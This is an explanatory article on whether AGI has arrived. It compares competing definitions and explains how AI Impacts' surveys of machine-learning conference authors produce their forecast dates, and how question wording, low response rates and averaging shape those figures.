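# Has AGI arrived? What researchers at machine-learning conferences say

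## What the question means and who is asked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks humans can do. Researchers have never agreed on a test for it. That mattered little while no system came close, but it became a practical problem in September 2026, when OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said "we're into the AGI era now". Days later Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, went further, saying AGI was here, as Revell reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

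The researchers who publish at the large machine-learning conferences give much later dates for what sounds like the same event. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed them since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports its latest survey, which was conducted in December 2024. Taken together, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could outdo human workers at every task by 2042, and at every occupation only by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an account in the Hungarian business press. They answered about 21 months before Astra came out, so they were not assessing that model. But a good part of the gap between "now" and "2042" exists because Brockman, Huang and the survey respondents were talking about different thresholds.

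### Five thresholds

AGI is the most loosely defined of them. Brockman called the definition "blurry" and recalled that OpenAI's founders had expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, which never came. The AGI Society, a scholarly body that works on general intelligence, examined his claim and Huang's in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

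Those who do define AGI differ considerably on how capable it must be. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, Cybernews described AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* sets a higher standard, under which an AGI should beat humans at any task that involves thinking or reasoning. A system could meet the Cybernews definition and still be years from meeting TechRadar's.

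High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the AI Impacts survey's own term, and much stricter. In the published report on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, say it exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Nearly every word raises the bar above AGI:

- "Unaided" rules out a system that needs a person to check its work.
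- "Every task" takes in physical work. The same survey asks about wiring a house and folding laundry, and an AI that can only think would fail at both.
- "More cheaply" brings in the price. A machine that matched a surgeon at ten times the cost would not count.

The definition is lenient because respondents exclude tasks where being human matters in itself, such as serving on a jury, and judge what is feasible, even if nobody adopts it. They also assume that science continues without major disruption.

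Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the same idea applied to jobs. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL arrives when that is true of every occupation. Before giving a date, survey respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then a job they expect to be among the last automated. The definitions of HLMI and FAOL nearly coincide, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues are surprised that respondents date them decades apart and say they do not know why.

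Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whatever the system's inner abilities. A narrow system could meet this definition without being AGI if it sped up chemistry and materials science enough to transform the economy. AGI, meanwhile, might change little for a while if few people used it or could afford to run it.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, and each generation speeds up the next. People often cite the amount of AI research that AI already does as evidence for it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses a scale of six levels, from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, full autonomy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that more than 90% of its work is at AL3 ("AI collaborates") or higher. In November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using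 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. The share of Anthropic's work is smaller at higher levels of the scale. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March.

These numbers come from the companies themselves and measure how much of the work AI does. They don't show whether each generation of AI speeds up the next. The AI Impacts survey addresses that more directly. It asks respondents how likely it is that, once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

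A system that proves theorems as well as the best mathematicians but cannot run a small business without human help could meet one threshold for AGI and fall far short of another.

| Threshold | Does the system pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AGI as Cybernews worded it | Arguable | Someone has to decide whether its range of tasks is "wide" |
| AGI as TechRadar describes it | No | Running a business takes reasoning, and people still do it better |
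| HLMI | No | A single failed task is enough |
| FAOL | No | Business owners still have an occupation that machines cannot take over |
| Transformative AI | Possibly | It depends on what people build with the theorems |
| Recursive self-improvement | Possibly | AI research needs mathematics and code far more than shopkeeping |

Two honest researchers could watch this system at work, agree on everything it did, and still give opposite answers to "has AGI arrived?".

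Astra is a real example of the same unevenness. The AGI Society's list of results from OpenAI includes 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), and 41.4% on AutomationBench (automated work). The tests do not share a scale, so the 41.4% may partly reflect a harder test. Still, someone who requires AGI to be strong in mathematics will read the list differently from someone who requires it to work unaided.

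### Two meanings of "post-AGI"

Conference researchers also use the phrase "post-AGI", which has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can be a claim that AGI already exists, like Brockman's "AGI era". It can also be an assumption for planning. An economist who models wages in a post-AGI economy, or an organiser who plans a session on post-AGI institutions, supposes that AGI will exist at some point and asks what would follow. Even someone who thinks AGI is thirty years away can do this work.

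Readers can rarely tell from a title alone which meaning the speaker has in mind. At ICML in July 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave a talk called "What will be left for us to work on?" (AIhub, 2026). A speaker could ask that question because they think machines have already taken over much of research, but could equally ask it because they doubt this and want the audience to think about what lasts. Anyone who counts "post-AGI" events as votes for the arrival of AGI is therefore including some people who don't believe it has arrived.

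### The conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly through conferences rather than journals. They usually submit a paper to an annual conference with a fixed deadline, where volunteer reviewers, most of them researchers in the same field, judge it over a few months. Their careers depend on the outcome, as careers in other fields depend on journal papers.

The Korea Times' *LG Uplus advances smartphone AI with breakthrough papers at top global conference* (2026) ranks NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) as the three most prestigious venues. The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) covers AI more broadly, including older branches such as planning and logic. Since 2023 the AI Impacts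 survey has drawn its sample from these four, plus the conference IJCAI and the journal JMLR.

Machine-learning conferences have grown very large. ICML 2026, in Seoul, received 24,661 submissions, about 98% more than the year before, according to *Рекорды, робототехника и эффективность* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The organisers accepted 6,552 of them, or about 27%. They gave 168 papers a talk and showed nearly 6,000 as posters. They counted 20,456 on-site registrations, and official tickets sold out for the first time. In its October newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) announced that its 2026 conference would have a main site in Sydney from 6 to 12 December and satellites in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December.

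A conference as large as ICML covers a wide range of subjects. In 2026, authors presented work on brain imaging, watermark removal and faster software for graph networks, among thousands of other things, and roughly one submission in four mentioned "agentic AI", meaning systems that act on their own. Reviewers check whether a paper's contribution is new and sound. They have no reason to ask a specialist in graph networks when she expects AGI, and accepting her paper does not mean they have assessed her opinion about it.

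"Accepted at NeurIPS" can also mean different things. The conference site, NeurIPS's *2026 Conference*, has separate calls for main-track papers, position papers (peer-reviewed papers that argue for a view instead of reporting a new method or result), tutorials and workshops. A workshop is a one-day meeting on a single theme, run by its own organisers.

NeurIPS (2026) reported that it had accepted 102 of 477 proposals for its 2026 workshops, with 48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. At least two reviewers read each proposal and weighed its scientific merit, potential impact, logistics, and the quality and diversity of its speakers. The organisers then balanced the programme across research areas. So when NeurIPS accepts a workshop, it judges the theme worth a day of discussion but does not commit itself to the workshop's premise.

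Workshops mostly issue their own calls for papers, but press reports tend not to distinguish workshop papers from main conference papers. The Korea Times announced two LG Uplus papers as breakthroughs at a top global conference, when they were papers at a workshop on AI for phones. Similarly, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that an automated pipeline wrote a paper that passed peer review. The paper passed at a workshop held at a leading venue, where the standard is different from the main track's.

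### Authors, attendees and speakers

"Researchers at NeurIPS think..." can refer to three groups of people, and the groups differ in who gets in.

Authors are people whose papers passed peer review, and they are the easiest of the three groups to sample because the proceedings list their names. For its latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. Such a list covers many subfields and countries but misses people who do not publish. This matters for questions about AGI because the companies that build the most capable models have been publishing less at these venues. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks researchers at those companies are probably under-represented in its sample.

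Attendees get in by buying a ticket, so they include engineers, recruiters, investors and students without a paper as well as many authors. Plenty of other authors stay home because a co-author is presenting the work or because they lack the money or a visa. The host city also affects who attends, and so may affect the answers. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. A show of hands in Seoul could therefore differ from one in Atlanta even if the field's overall views were the same.

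NeurIPS 2026 has 13 invited speakers across three sites, each with its own emphasis: six in Sydney (scientific discovery and industrial applications), four in Paris (mathematical foundations, explainability and climate) and three in Atlanta (robotics and effects on communities and energy systems). The organisers want talks that thousands of people will find worth hearing, rather than a fair sample of opinion, which 13 people could not provide. But speakers reach a large audience and can explain what they mean, unlike survey respondents who only tick boxes.

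### What each kind of evidence can answer

Repeated surveys of authors can show what dates a large and fairly well-defined group gives for a stated threshold, and how those dates change from round to round, but not whether the group is right. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Surveys of other groups, such as professional forecasters, help show whether the authors' dates are peculiar to authors.

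Pollsters can ask directly whether AGI already exists, a question missing from surveys about future dates, but short polls often reach only a hundred people or so. Interviewers reach even fewer, but in a long interview they can learn what a person means by AGI and what evidence would change her mind. Workshops and position papers show which premises reviewers allow their colleagues to build on. Keynotes show what a few prominent people chose to tell a large audience.

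All of this is evidence about researchers' opinions. Assessing the systems themselves requires tests of specific models, and a test can settle whether AGI has arrived only for someone who accepts the definition of AGI it uses.

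## Surveys of conference authors since 2016

AI Impacts calls its survey of conference authors the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace, who leads the project, ran it in 2016 and then every year from 2022 to 2024. Her team kept the questions nearly identical each time, so changes in the answers should mostly reflect changes in researchers' views. AI Impacts describes the survey as the largest and longest-running of its kind.

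### The four rounds

The table shows the years by which respondents, taken together, expected a 10% and a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and of full automation of labor (FAOL).

| Fielded | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | – | – | 2061 | before 2037 | after 2121 |
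| June–August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | – | 2029 | 2060 | – | 2164 |
| October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | the same six | 1,580 | 10% | – | 2042 | – | 2098 |

The 2016 entries for FAOL are limits worked out from Grace and colleagues' comparisons between rounds. They put the 50% date for FAOL more than sixty years after the HLMI date in each of the first three rounds, and note that the 10% date was earlier in 2016 than in 2023. The 15% response rate is one a reader cited in a comment under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). For December 2024, Portfolio reports 2,052 replies, from which the team removed those from people it had invited by mistake.

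The predicted date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reran the 2016 survey with authors from the same two conferences, but its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) added four more venues. If authors at the added venues expected HLMI sooner, they could have made the predicted date earlier without anyone changing their mind. Grace and colleagues looked for such an effect and found no notable one. The 2023 survey used nearly the same questions as the 2022 survey, so the questions can't explain the drop either.

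A likelier reason is that, in the fourteen months between the two rounds, researchers saw OpenAI launch ChatGPT and GPT-4, Anthropic launch its first two Claude models, and governments begin to discuss regulation. The survey can't separate the effect of the models from that of the publicity around them.

It is easy to overstate the trend by counting years of waiting instead of comparing dates. In 2016 respondents expected HLMI in 45 years, and in December 2024 they expected it in 18. The wait became 27 years shorter, but eight of those years simply went by. The date itself moved by 19 years, from 2061 to 2042. When Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, first reported the 2022 result, she wrote that the timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016, although the date had moved only from 2061 to 2059. (Her team later cleaned the data again and got 2060,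 the figure in the table. Portfolio still uses 2059.)

The FAOL date also fell, by 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and by another 18 in 2024. It was still later than the HLMI date by 104 years in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, so the forecast depends more on which question is asked than on which of these surveys is used. Fewer people answer the FAOL question (774 in 2023, against 1,714 for HLMI), so its date is probably less stable. But Grace and colleagues tested the drop from 2022 to 2023 among respondents who named years, and found that chance alone would rarely produce one so large (p = 0.0052).

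### How thousands of answers become one date

No respondent has to believe in 2042. AI Impacts calculates the date in four steps, which Grace and colleagues describe for the 2023 round:

1. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them receive fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take to reach each. The other half receive fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and give the probability that the milestone arrives within each.
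2. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three pairs. The curve shows how likely that person thinks it is that HLMI will have arrived by any given year.
3. For each future year, the team averages the probabilities from all the curves, giving the two halves of the sample equal weight.
4. The year in which the average reaches 50% becomes the headline date.

The curves in the second step come from the gamma family. A gamma curve starts at 0% today and climbs towards 100%, and it can climb quickly or have a very long tail. Two numbers fix it, one for its shape and one for its scale. When the shape is 2, the probability that the event has happened after t years is

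F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) · e^(−t/θ)

where θ is the scale in years. A larger θ stretches the curve and pushes every date further out.

Take three invented respondents. Ada gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 15 and 90% within 35. Ben's answers are 6, 20 and 47 years. Cleo is a sceptic, and hers are 30, 100 and 235. Gamma curves with shape 2 and scales of 9, 12 and 60 years pass within two years of every one of these answers. They give the following chances that HLMI has arrived:

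| Years from now | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 20% | 1% | 17% |
| 20 | 65% | 50% | 4% | 40% |
| 26 | 78% | 64% | 7% | 50% |
| 40 | 94% | 85% | 14% | 64% |

The average probability reaches 50% after 26 years. The three people's own 50% dates are 15, 20 and 100 years away, which gives a median of 20 years and a mean of 45. If all three had answered in December 2024, the survey's method would give 2050, the median 2044 and the mean 2069. Each date is calculated correctly, and they differ because they summarise the same people's answers in different ways.

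AI Impacts' method limits how far one extreme answer can shift the result. If Cleo had said 500 years instead of 100, and lengthened her other answers to match, the mean of the dates would rise from 45 years to 178. The average curve would reach 50% after about 28 years instead of 26, because Cleo already contributed only 7% at that point and can't contribute less than zero.

Sceptics affect the average much more towards the far end of the curve. Even if Ada and Ben are both certain that HLMI will have arrived by a given year, they can raise the average only to 67%, and the rest has to come from Cleo. The average therefore takes 146 years to reach 90%, although Ada's forecast reaches it in 35 years and Ben's in 47. A few very early dates can also pull the near end of the curve forward. An average curve usually shows much more uncertainty than a typical respondent feels, because it combines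 each respondent's own uncertainty with the disagreement between respondents.

The 2016 answers on FAOL seem to show this happening in real data. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that round, lists median answers of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. The median date for a 10% chance was therefore 2066, about thirty years later than on the average curve, which reached 10% before 2037. One would expect such a gap if a minority gave early dates, but averaging may not explain all of it, since the two figures may not cover exactly the same respondents.

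Tom Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published by AI Impacts in 2024, reanalyzes the 2023 survey data. According to AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he changed several parts of the earlier analysis and released his code so that anyone can run their own. Others can now check how much the choice of method affects the results.

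### How much individuals disagree

In the 2023 round, the average curve put the chance of HLMI by 2027 at 10%. So, as a group, researchers did not dismiss the possibility of machines outdoing people at everything within about four years. But the average doesn't show how many of them took it seriously, because it would be the same if every respondent had said 10% or if one in ten had been certain and the rest had ruled it out.

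Individual curves that Grace and colleagues selected at random and plotted next to the average vary enormously in both 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts wrote in its summary of the 2023 results that individuals "disagreed a lot".

The 2023 chart can give the impression that researchers agreed more than in 2022, since the band of uncertainty around the average is narrower. Grace and colleagues warn against this reading. They had about four times as many respondents, so they could estimate the average opinion more precisely, but individual opinions had not moved closer together. A survey of ten thousand researchers could estimate the average to within a few months without showing whether a forecast of five years or one of a hundred is more credible.

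Respondents were only partly aware of how widely their dates for HLMI varied. When the team asked 671 of them how far they thought they differed from the typical AI researcher on its timing, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and only 10% said "a lot". Either some of the 44% misjudged their colleagues or they regard a difference of a decade or two as small.

### Nearer milestones

Dates for HLMI are hard to judge because respondents have to imagine every task at once. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked about 39 specific tasks. Each respondent saw four of them, so each task received about 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. A task could therefore count as feasible well before any AI had been seen to do it.

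Respondents gave most of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years (by 2033). They saw at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing site from scratch, write a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's new one, and download and fine-tune a language model on its own. They gave the same odds by 2033 for folding laundry and for beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after only 20 minutes of play.

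Grace and colleagues say that all but four of the tasks met the ten-year mark, but then list six that did not:

| Task | Years until a 50% chance | Calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world after spending time in it | 12 | 2035 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 12 | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 | 2040 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 | 2042 |
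| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 | 2050 |

Four of the six are research tasks, a striking choice for people who do research for a living. They made a similar choice when the team asked them to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Computer and mathematical occupations drew the most answers (91), ahead of the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39). Respondents may understand the difficulties of their own work better than those of other jobs, and they may also value their own work more highly.

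The last row of the table fits badly with the HLMI forecast. Respondents gave 2050 as the date for machines to solve a major open problem in mathematics, three years after the date by which they gave even odds that machines would do every task better than people. Both forecasts could be right, because a machine could be better than mathematicians at attacking a problem that neither has solved. But the mismatch probably arose because nobody compared the two answers. The groups who saw the two questions only partly overlapped, and the team did not ask anyone to make their own dates consistent.

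Forecasts for single tasks also moved far less than the forecast for when AI could do every task. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. If researchers thought AI had suddenly become much more capable, one might expect the forecasts for single tasks to move a good deal too. The difference is partly arithmetic, since a task already expected in six years cannot move 13 years earlier, but that doesn't explain why about a third of the tasks moved later. It looks as though the news of 2023 affected researchers' general sense of where AI was heading, and so their overall forecast, more than their judgement of particular tasks.

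### How fast researchers think AI is moving

Researchers mostly think progress in their own field has sped up. In 2016, 65% said they had seen more progress in the second half of their career than in the first, 24% saw no difference and 11% saw less. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents about their time in their own area of AI, and most again reported faster progress. The median respondent had worked in that area for only five years, so a typical answer compared the latest two and a half years with the two and a half before. These answers are useful testimony about recent work, but they provide little evidence about long-run acceleration.

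In 2023, the team also asked what had driven progress in AI. Respondents estimated how much slower AI would have advanced over the past decade with only half as much of one of five inputs. They thought halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least, with funding and training data in between. Because respondents thought all five mattered a good deal, Grace and colleagues argue that the results count against the common view that cheaper computing explains nearly all the progress. They also acknowledge that far too many people answered that halving an input would have made no difference or would have eliminated all progress, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

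The 2016 respondents expected HLMI to lead to a large but fairly slow change. Their median estimate was a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. They were more doubtful about an intelligence explosion, the very rapid growth in capability that recursive self-improvement might set off. Only 29% thought the argument for it was more likely right than wrong, 21% gave it about even odds, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely to be right. These answers predate public use of large language models, so they are a baseline for later surveys rather than evidence of what researchers think today.

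### Whether they want it

Forecasts of when HLMI will arrive don't show whether respondents are looking forward to it. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked which worldwide pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Portfolio reports an almost even split, with no majority for speeding up or slowing down: 34% preferred a faster pace than the current one, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace had grown from 5% to 9%.

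Since 2016, respondents have also given some probability to both very good and very bad outcomes. That year, the median estimates for the long-run effect of HLMI were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 20% for a neutral one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. (These add up to 80% because each median was calculated separately.) In 2023, 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

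The most widely quoted figure is the chance of catastrophe. In December 2024, respondents gave a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median had been 5% a year earlier. The question also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control. The team pooled 1,489 answers to three versions of the question and found that 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

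In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the writer Richard Hanania uses the same round to show how little an outsider can learn from such numbers. A quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more, with some answering 100%. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything", which is fair for this question but too strong for the survey as a whole. In the same round, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, up from 47% in 2016. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of machine-learning researchers, gives the 2016 figure for comparison.

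Respondents also largely agreed about familiar dangers over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, was a substantial or extreme concern for 83%, and large-scale manipulation of public opinion was for 77%. Between 69% and 72% were as worried about dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, about authoritarian control of populations and about growing inequality, while 46% were worried about powerful AI with badly set goals. None of the most common concerns depends on AGI, so a researcher can be very worried about AI and still expect HLMI to be decades away.

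### The age of the newest answers

The newest answers date from December 2024, so they predate every model released in 2025 and 2026, including Astra. A news story from autumn 2026 that says researchers "now" expect HLMI by 2042 is describing what they expected nearly two years earlier.

The latest round took about 21 months to appear, much longer than earlier ones. Grace posted the first results of the 2022 survey in August of that year, the same summer she collected them, and the paper on the October 2023 round followed in January 2024. Grace was still promising the latest results as "coming soon!" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she answers common doubts about the survey's methods. AI Impacts' notice of the 2024 round wrongly describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time, though the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023 and 1,580 for 2024.

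If AI Impacts repeated its survey today, the date would probably be earlier, but there is no good way to say by how much. The date came forward by 13 years in the fourteen months up to October 2023, and by five in the fourteen months after that. Another 24 months have passed since then, and many new models have come out. But the date barely moved from 2016 to 2022, even though AI also progressed a great deal in those years.

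AI Impacts asks when HLMI will arrive, so a new round with the same questions would not show whether researchers think AGI is already here. Its method assumes that HLMI lies ahead, since every gamma curve starts at 0% today. A respondent who believed that machines had already passed the threshold could only give very short dates or very high probabilities, and averaging would mix these with the answers of people who expect HLMI next year. The Cybernews poll asked directly whether AGI already exists, and 22.3% of respondents said it does, according to Playtech.

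## How wording, response rates and past accuracy affect the survey results

In 2023, conference authors gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. These two forecasts are inconsistent, so at least one of the dates must depend heavily on how the question was worded. Critics also object that few of the invited researchers answered, and that those who did have no track record as forecasters. The survey team has a reply to each objection, but some replies are much better than others.

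### Every task but not every job

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Once it exists, full automation of labor (FAOL) does too, because every occupation is made up of tasks. A surgeon, for example, reads scans, operates, talks to patients and decides what to do when something goes wrong. Fitting these tasks together is also a task, since it means deciding what to do next, so the machines can do the surgeon's whole job. The same argument applies to every other occupation.

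If machines can do every task, they can also do every occupation. But they might take over every occupation before they can do every task, because people do many things that belong to no job. A consistent forecaster therefore gives full automation of labor (FAOL) at least as high a chance as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) of arriving by any given year. If every respondent did this, the average FAOL date would be no later than the HLMI date, but in 2023 it was 69 years later.

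The definitions don't explain this. If anything, FAOL is easier to meet, because it requires only that machines "could be built" for each occupation. The FAOL question is also unlikely to have reached more sceptical people, since the team assigned the questions at random, as AI Impacts explains in its FAQ.

Grace and colleagues point to two other differences. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people who answered about FAOL could allow for wars and other disasters. The FAOL respondents had also just given automation dates for four specific occupations and for one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a specific job, such as surgeon, may have helped them notice obstacles that people asked about "every task" would miss.

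The missing assumption about disruption could account for part of the gap, but probably not most of it. The average forecast of Ada, Ben and Cleo, the invented forecasters from the last section, reaches 50% after 26 years. If we add a 20% chance that some disaster stops AI research for good before HLMI arrives, the new average reaches 50% when the old one reaches 62.5% (80% of 62.5% is 50%). That takes about 38 years, so the date moves by 12 years. Moving it by 69 years would require a chance of about 39% that research stops for good.

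Question order also has a problem as an explanation for the gap. In Grace and colleagues' chart of the 2023 forecasts, the dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers already come after the date for HLMI, so the gap appeared before anyone asked about all occupations together. This is a guess, but respondents may picture a task as something with a clear beginning and end, and a job as a position in which someone has to be trusted.

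The team also estimated the date indirectly, by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it and projecting that pace forward. For example, if an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, the whole distance would take twenty. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This gives the HLMI date some support, although reaching human level in one area is much easier than reaching it in every task.

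The gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) has been present since the first survey in 2016. Grace and colleagues give that year's FAOL date as 2138 in a table and 2136 in their text, at least 75 years after the HLMI date. Portfolio reports that the team still could not explain the gap after the December 2024 round.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

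Even within the HLMI question, the forecast date depends on whether respondents give years or probabilities. A consistent person would give the same forecast either way. If Ben thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years, he should answer "20 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked how likely HLMI is within 20 years.

In the 2023 survey, 875 people named the years by which they expected given probabilities, and their combined answers put a 50% chance at 2040. Another 837 named probabilities for given years, and their combined answers put it at 2057. The survey assigned the formats at random, so the difference almost certainly comes from the format. Grace and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. The headline date of 2047 combines the two groups' quite different answers.

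The survey team says it looks for wording effects on purpose. According to AI Impacts, it tried several wordings in early rounds, found that answers changed, and has kept all the versions since. Each round therefore mixes the same versions, which is a good reason to trust comparisons between rounds. Among respondents who named years, the HLMI date moved about 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and a shift that large would very rarely occur by chance (p = 0.0001). Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was shorter than the 2022 survey's combined forecast of 37 years.

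So the surveys are better at detecting changes in researchers' views than at establishing the date they have in mind. Grace and colleagues accept much of this, writing that if small changes in wording lead to large changes in answers, even the average answer to a particular question is not an accurate guide.

### The researchers who did not answer

In 2023 the team wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 failed. It received 2,778 responses from the 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%.

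Suppose half of the respondents hold some view. They make up 7.5% of everyone contacted, and nobody knows what the silent 85% think. If none of them share the view, the true share is 7.5%. If all of them do, it is 92.5%. In general, when a fraction r of the people contacted respond and a fraction p of those hold the view, the true share lies between

r · p and r · p + (1 − r)

The distance between the two limits is always 1 − r, where r is the response rate, so only a higher response rate can narrow it. A survey of two million people with a 15% response rate would have the same limits.

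| Round | Response rate | Lowest possible share if half of respondents hold a view | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17% | 8.5% | 91.5% |
| 2023 | 15% | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| December 2024 | 10% | 5% | 95% |

The limits also apply to the main forecast, because it is an average of probabilities. Respondents in 2023 gave HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2047. If everyone had answered, the average could in principle have been as low as 7.5% or as high as 92.5%.

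Neither extreme is plausible. If the true share were 25% instead of 50%, only about 21% of the people who didn't respond would hold the view. One would need a reason to think they differ that much from those who did.

In a comment under Grace's summary of the 2023 results, a reader argues that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks of AI, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that the surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which would make the predicted dates too early.

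The team tried to keep people's opinions from influencing whether they took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". After a pilot in which paid invitations drew substantially more responses than unpaid ones, the team offered $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes. It also sent at least four reminders. But the emails named the researchers and linked to earlier surveys, so recipients could find out more.

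Grace and colleagues then used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the people contacted overall, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These differences in response rate matter only if the groups also disagree about HLMI. Most groups' forecasts did not differ significantly, but respondents who were undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. They made up about 39% of respondents whose region the team knew. If they responded at 84% of the normal rate, they would be about 46% of the people contacted. Correcting for this would make the forecast date a little under a year earlier, much less than the 17-year gap between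 the two question formats.

The comparison can't rule out that respondents and non-respondents with the same job, region and citation count hold different opinions. It also treats industry as one group. Researchers at the leading AI companies may be too few to shift the average much, but their absence would still matter because they know the newest models best.

Dropout is a smaller problem. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. Dropout was higher in 2022, when only 73% finished.

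Enthusiasts for the subject did not dominate the sample either, since only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI might arrive. In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace writes that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of such machines gave the same median chance of a catastrophe as the full sample, 5%. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the 5% figure, but it applies to the estimates of risk, not to those of when HLMI will arrive.

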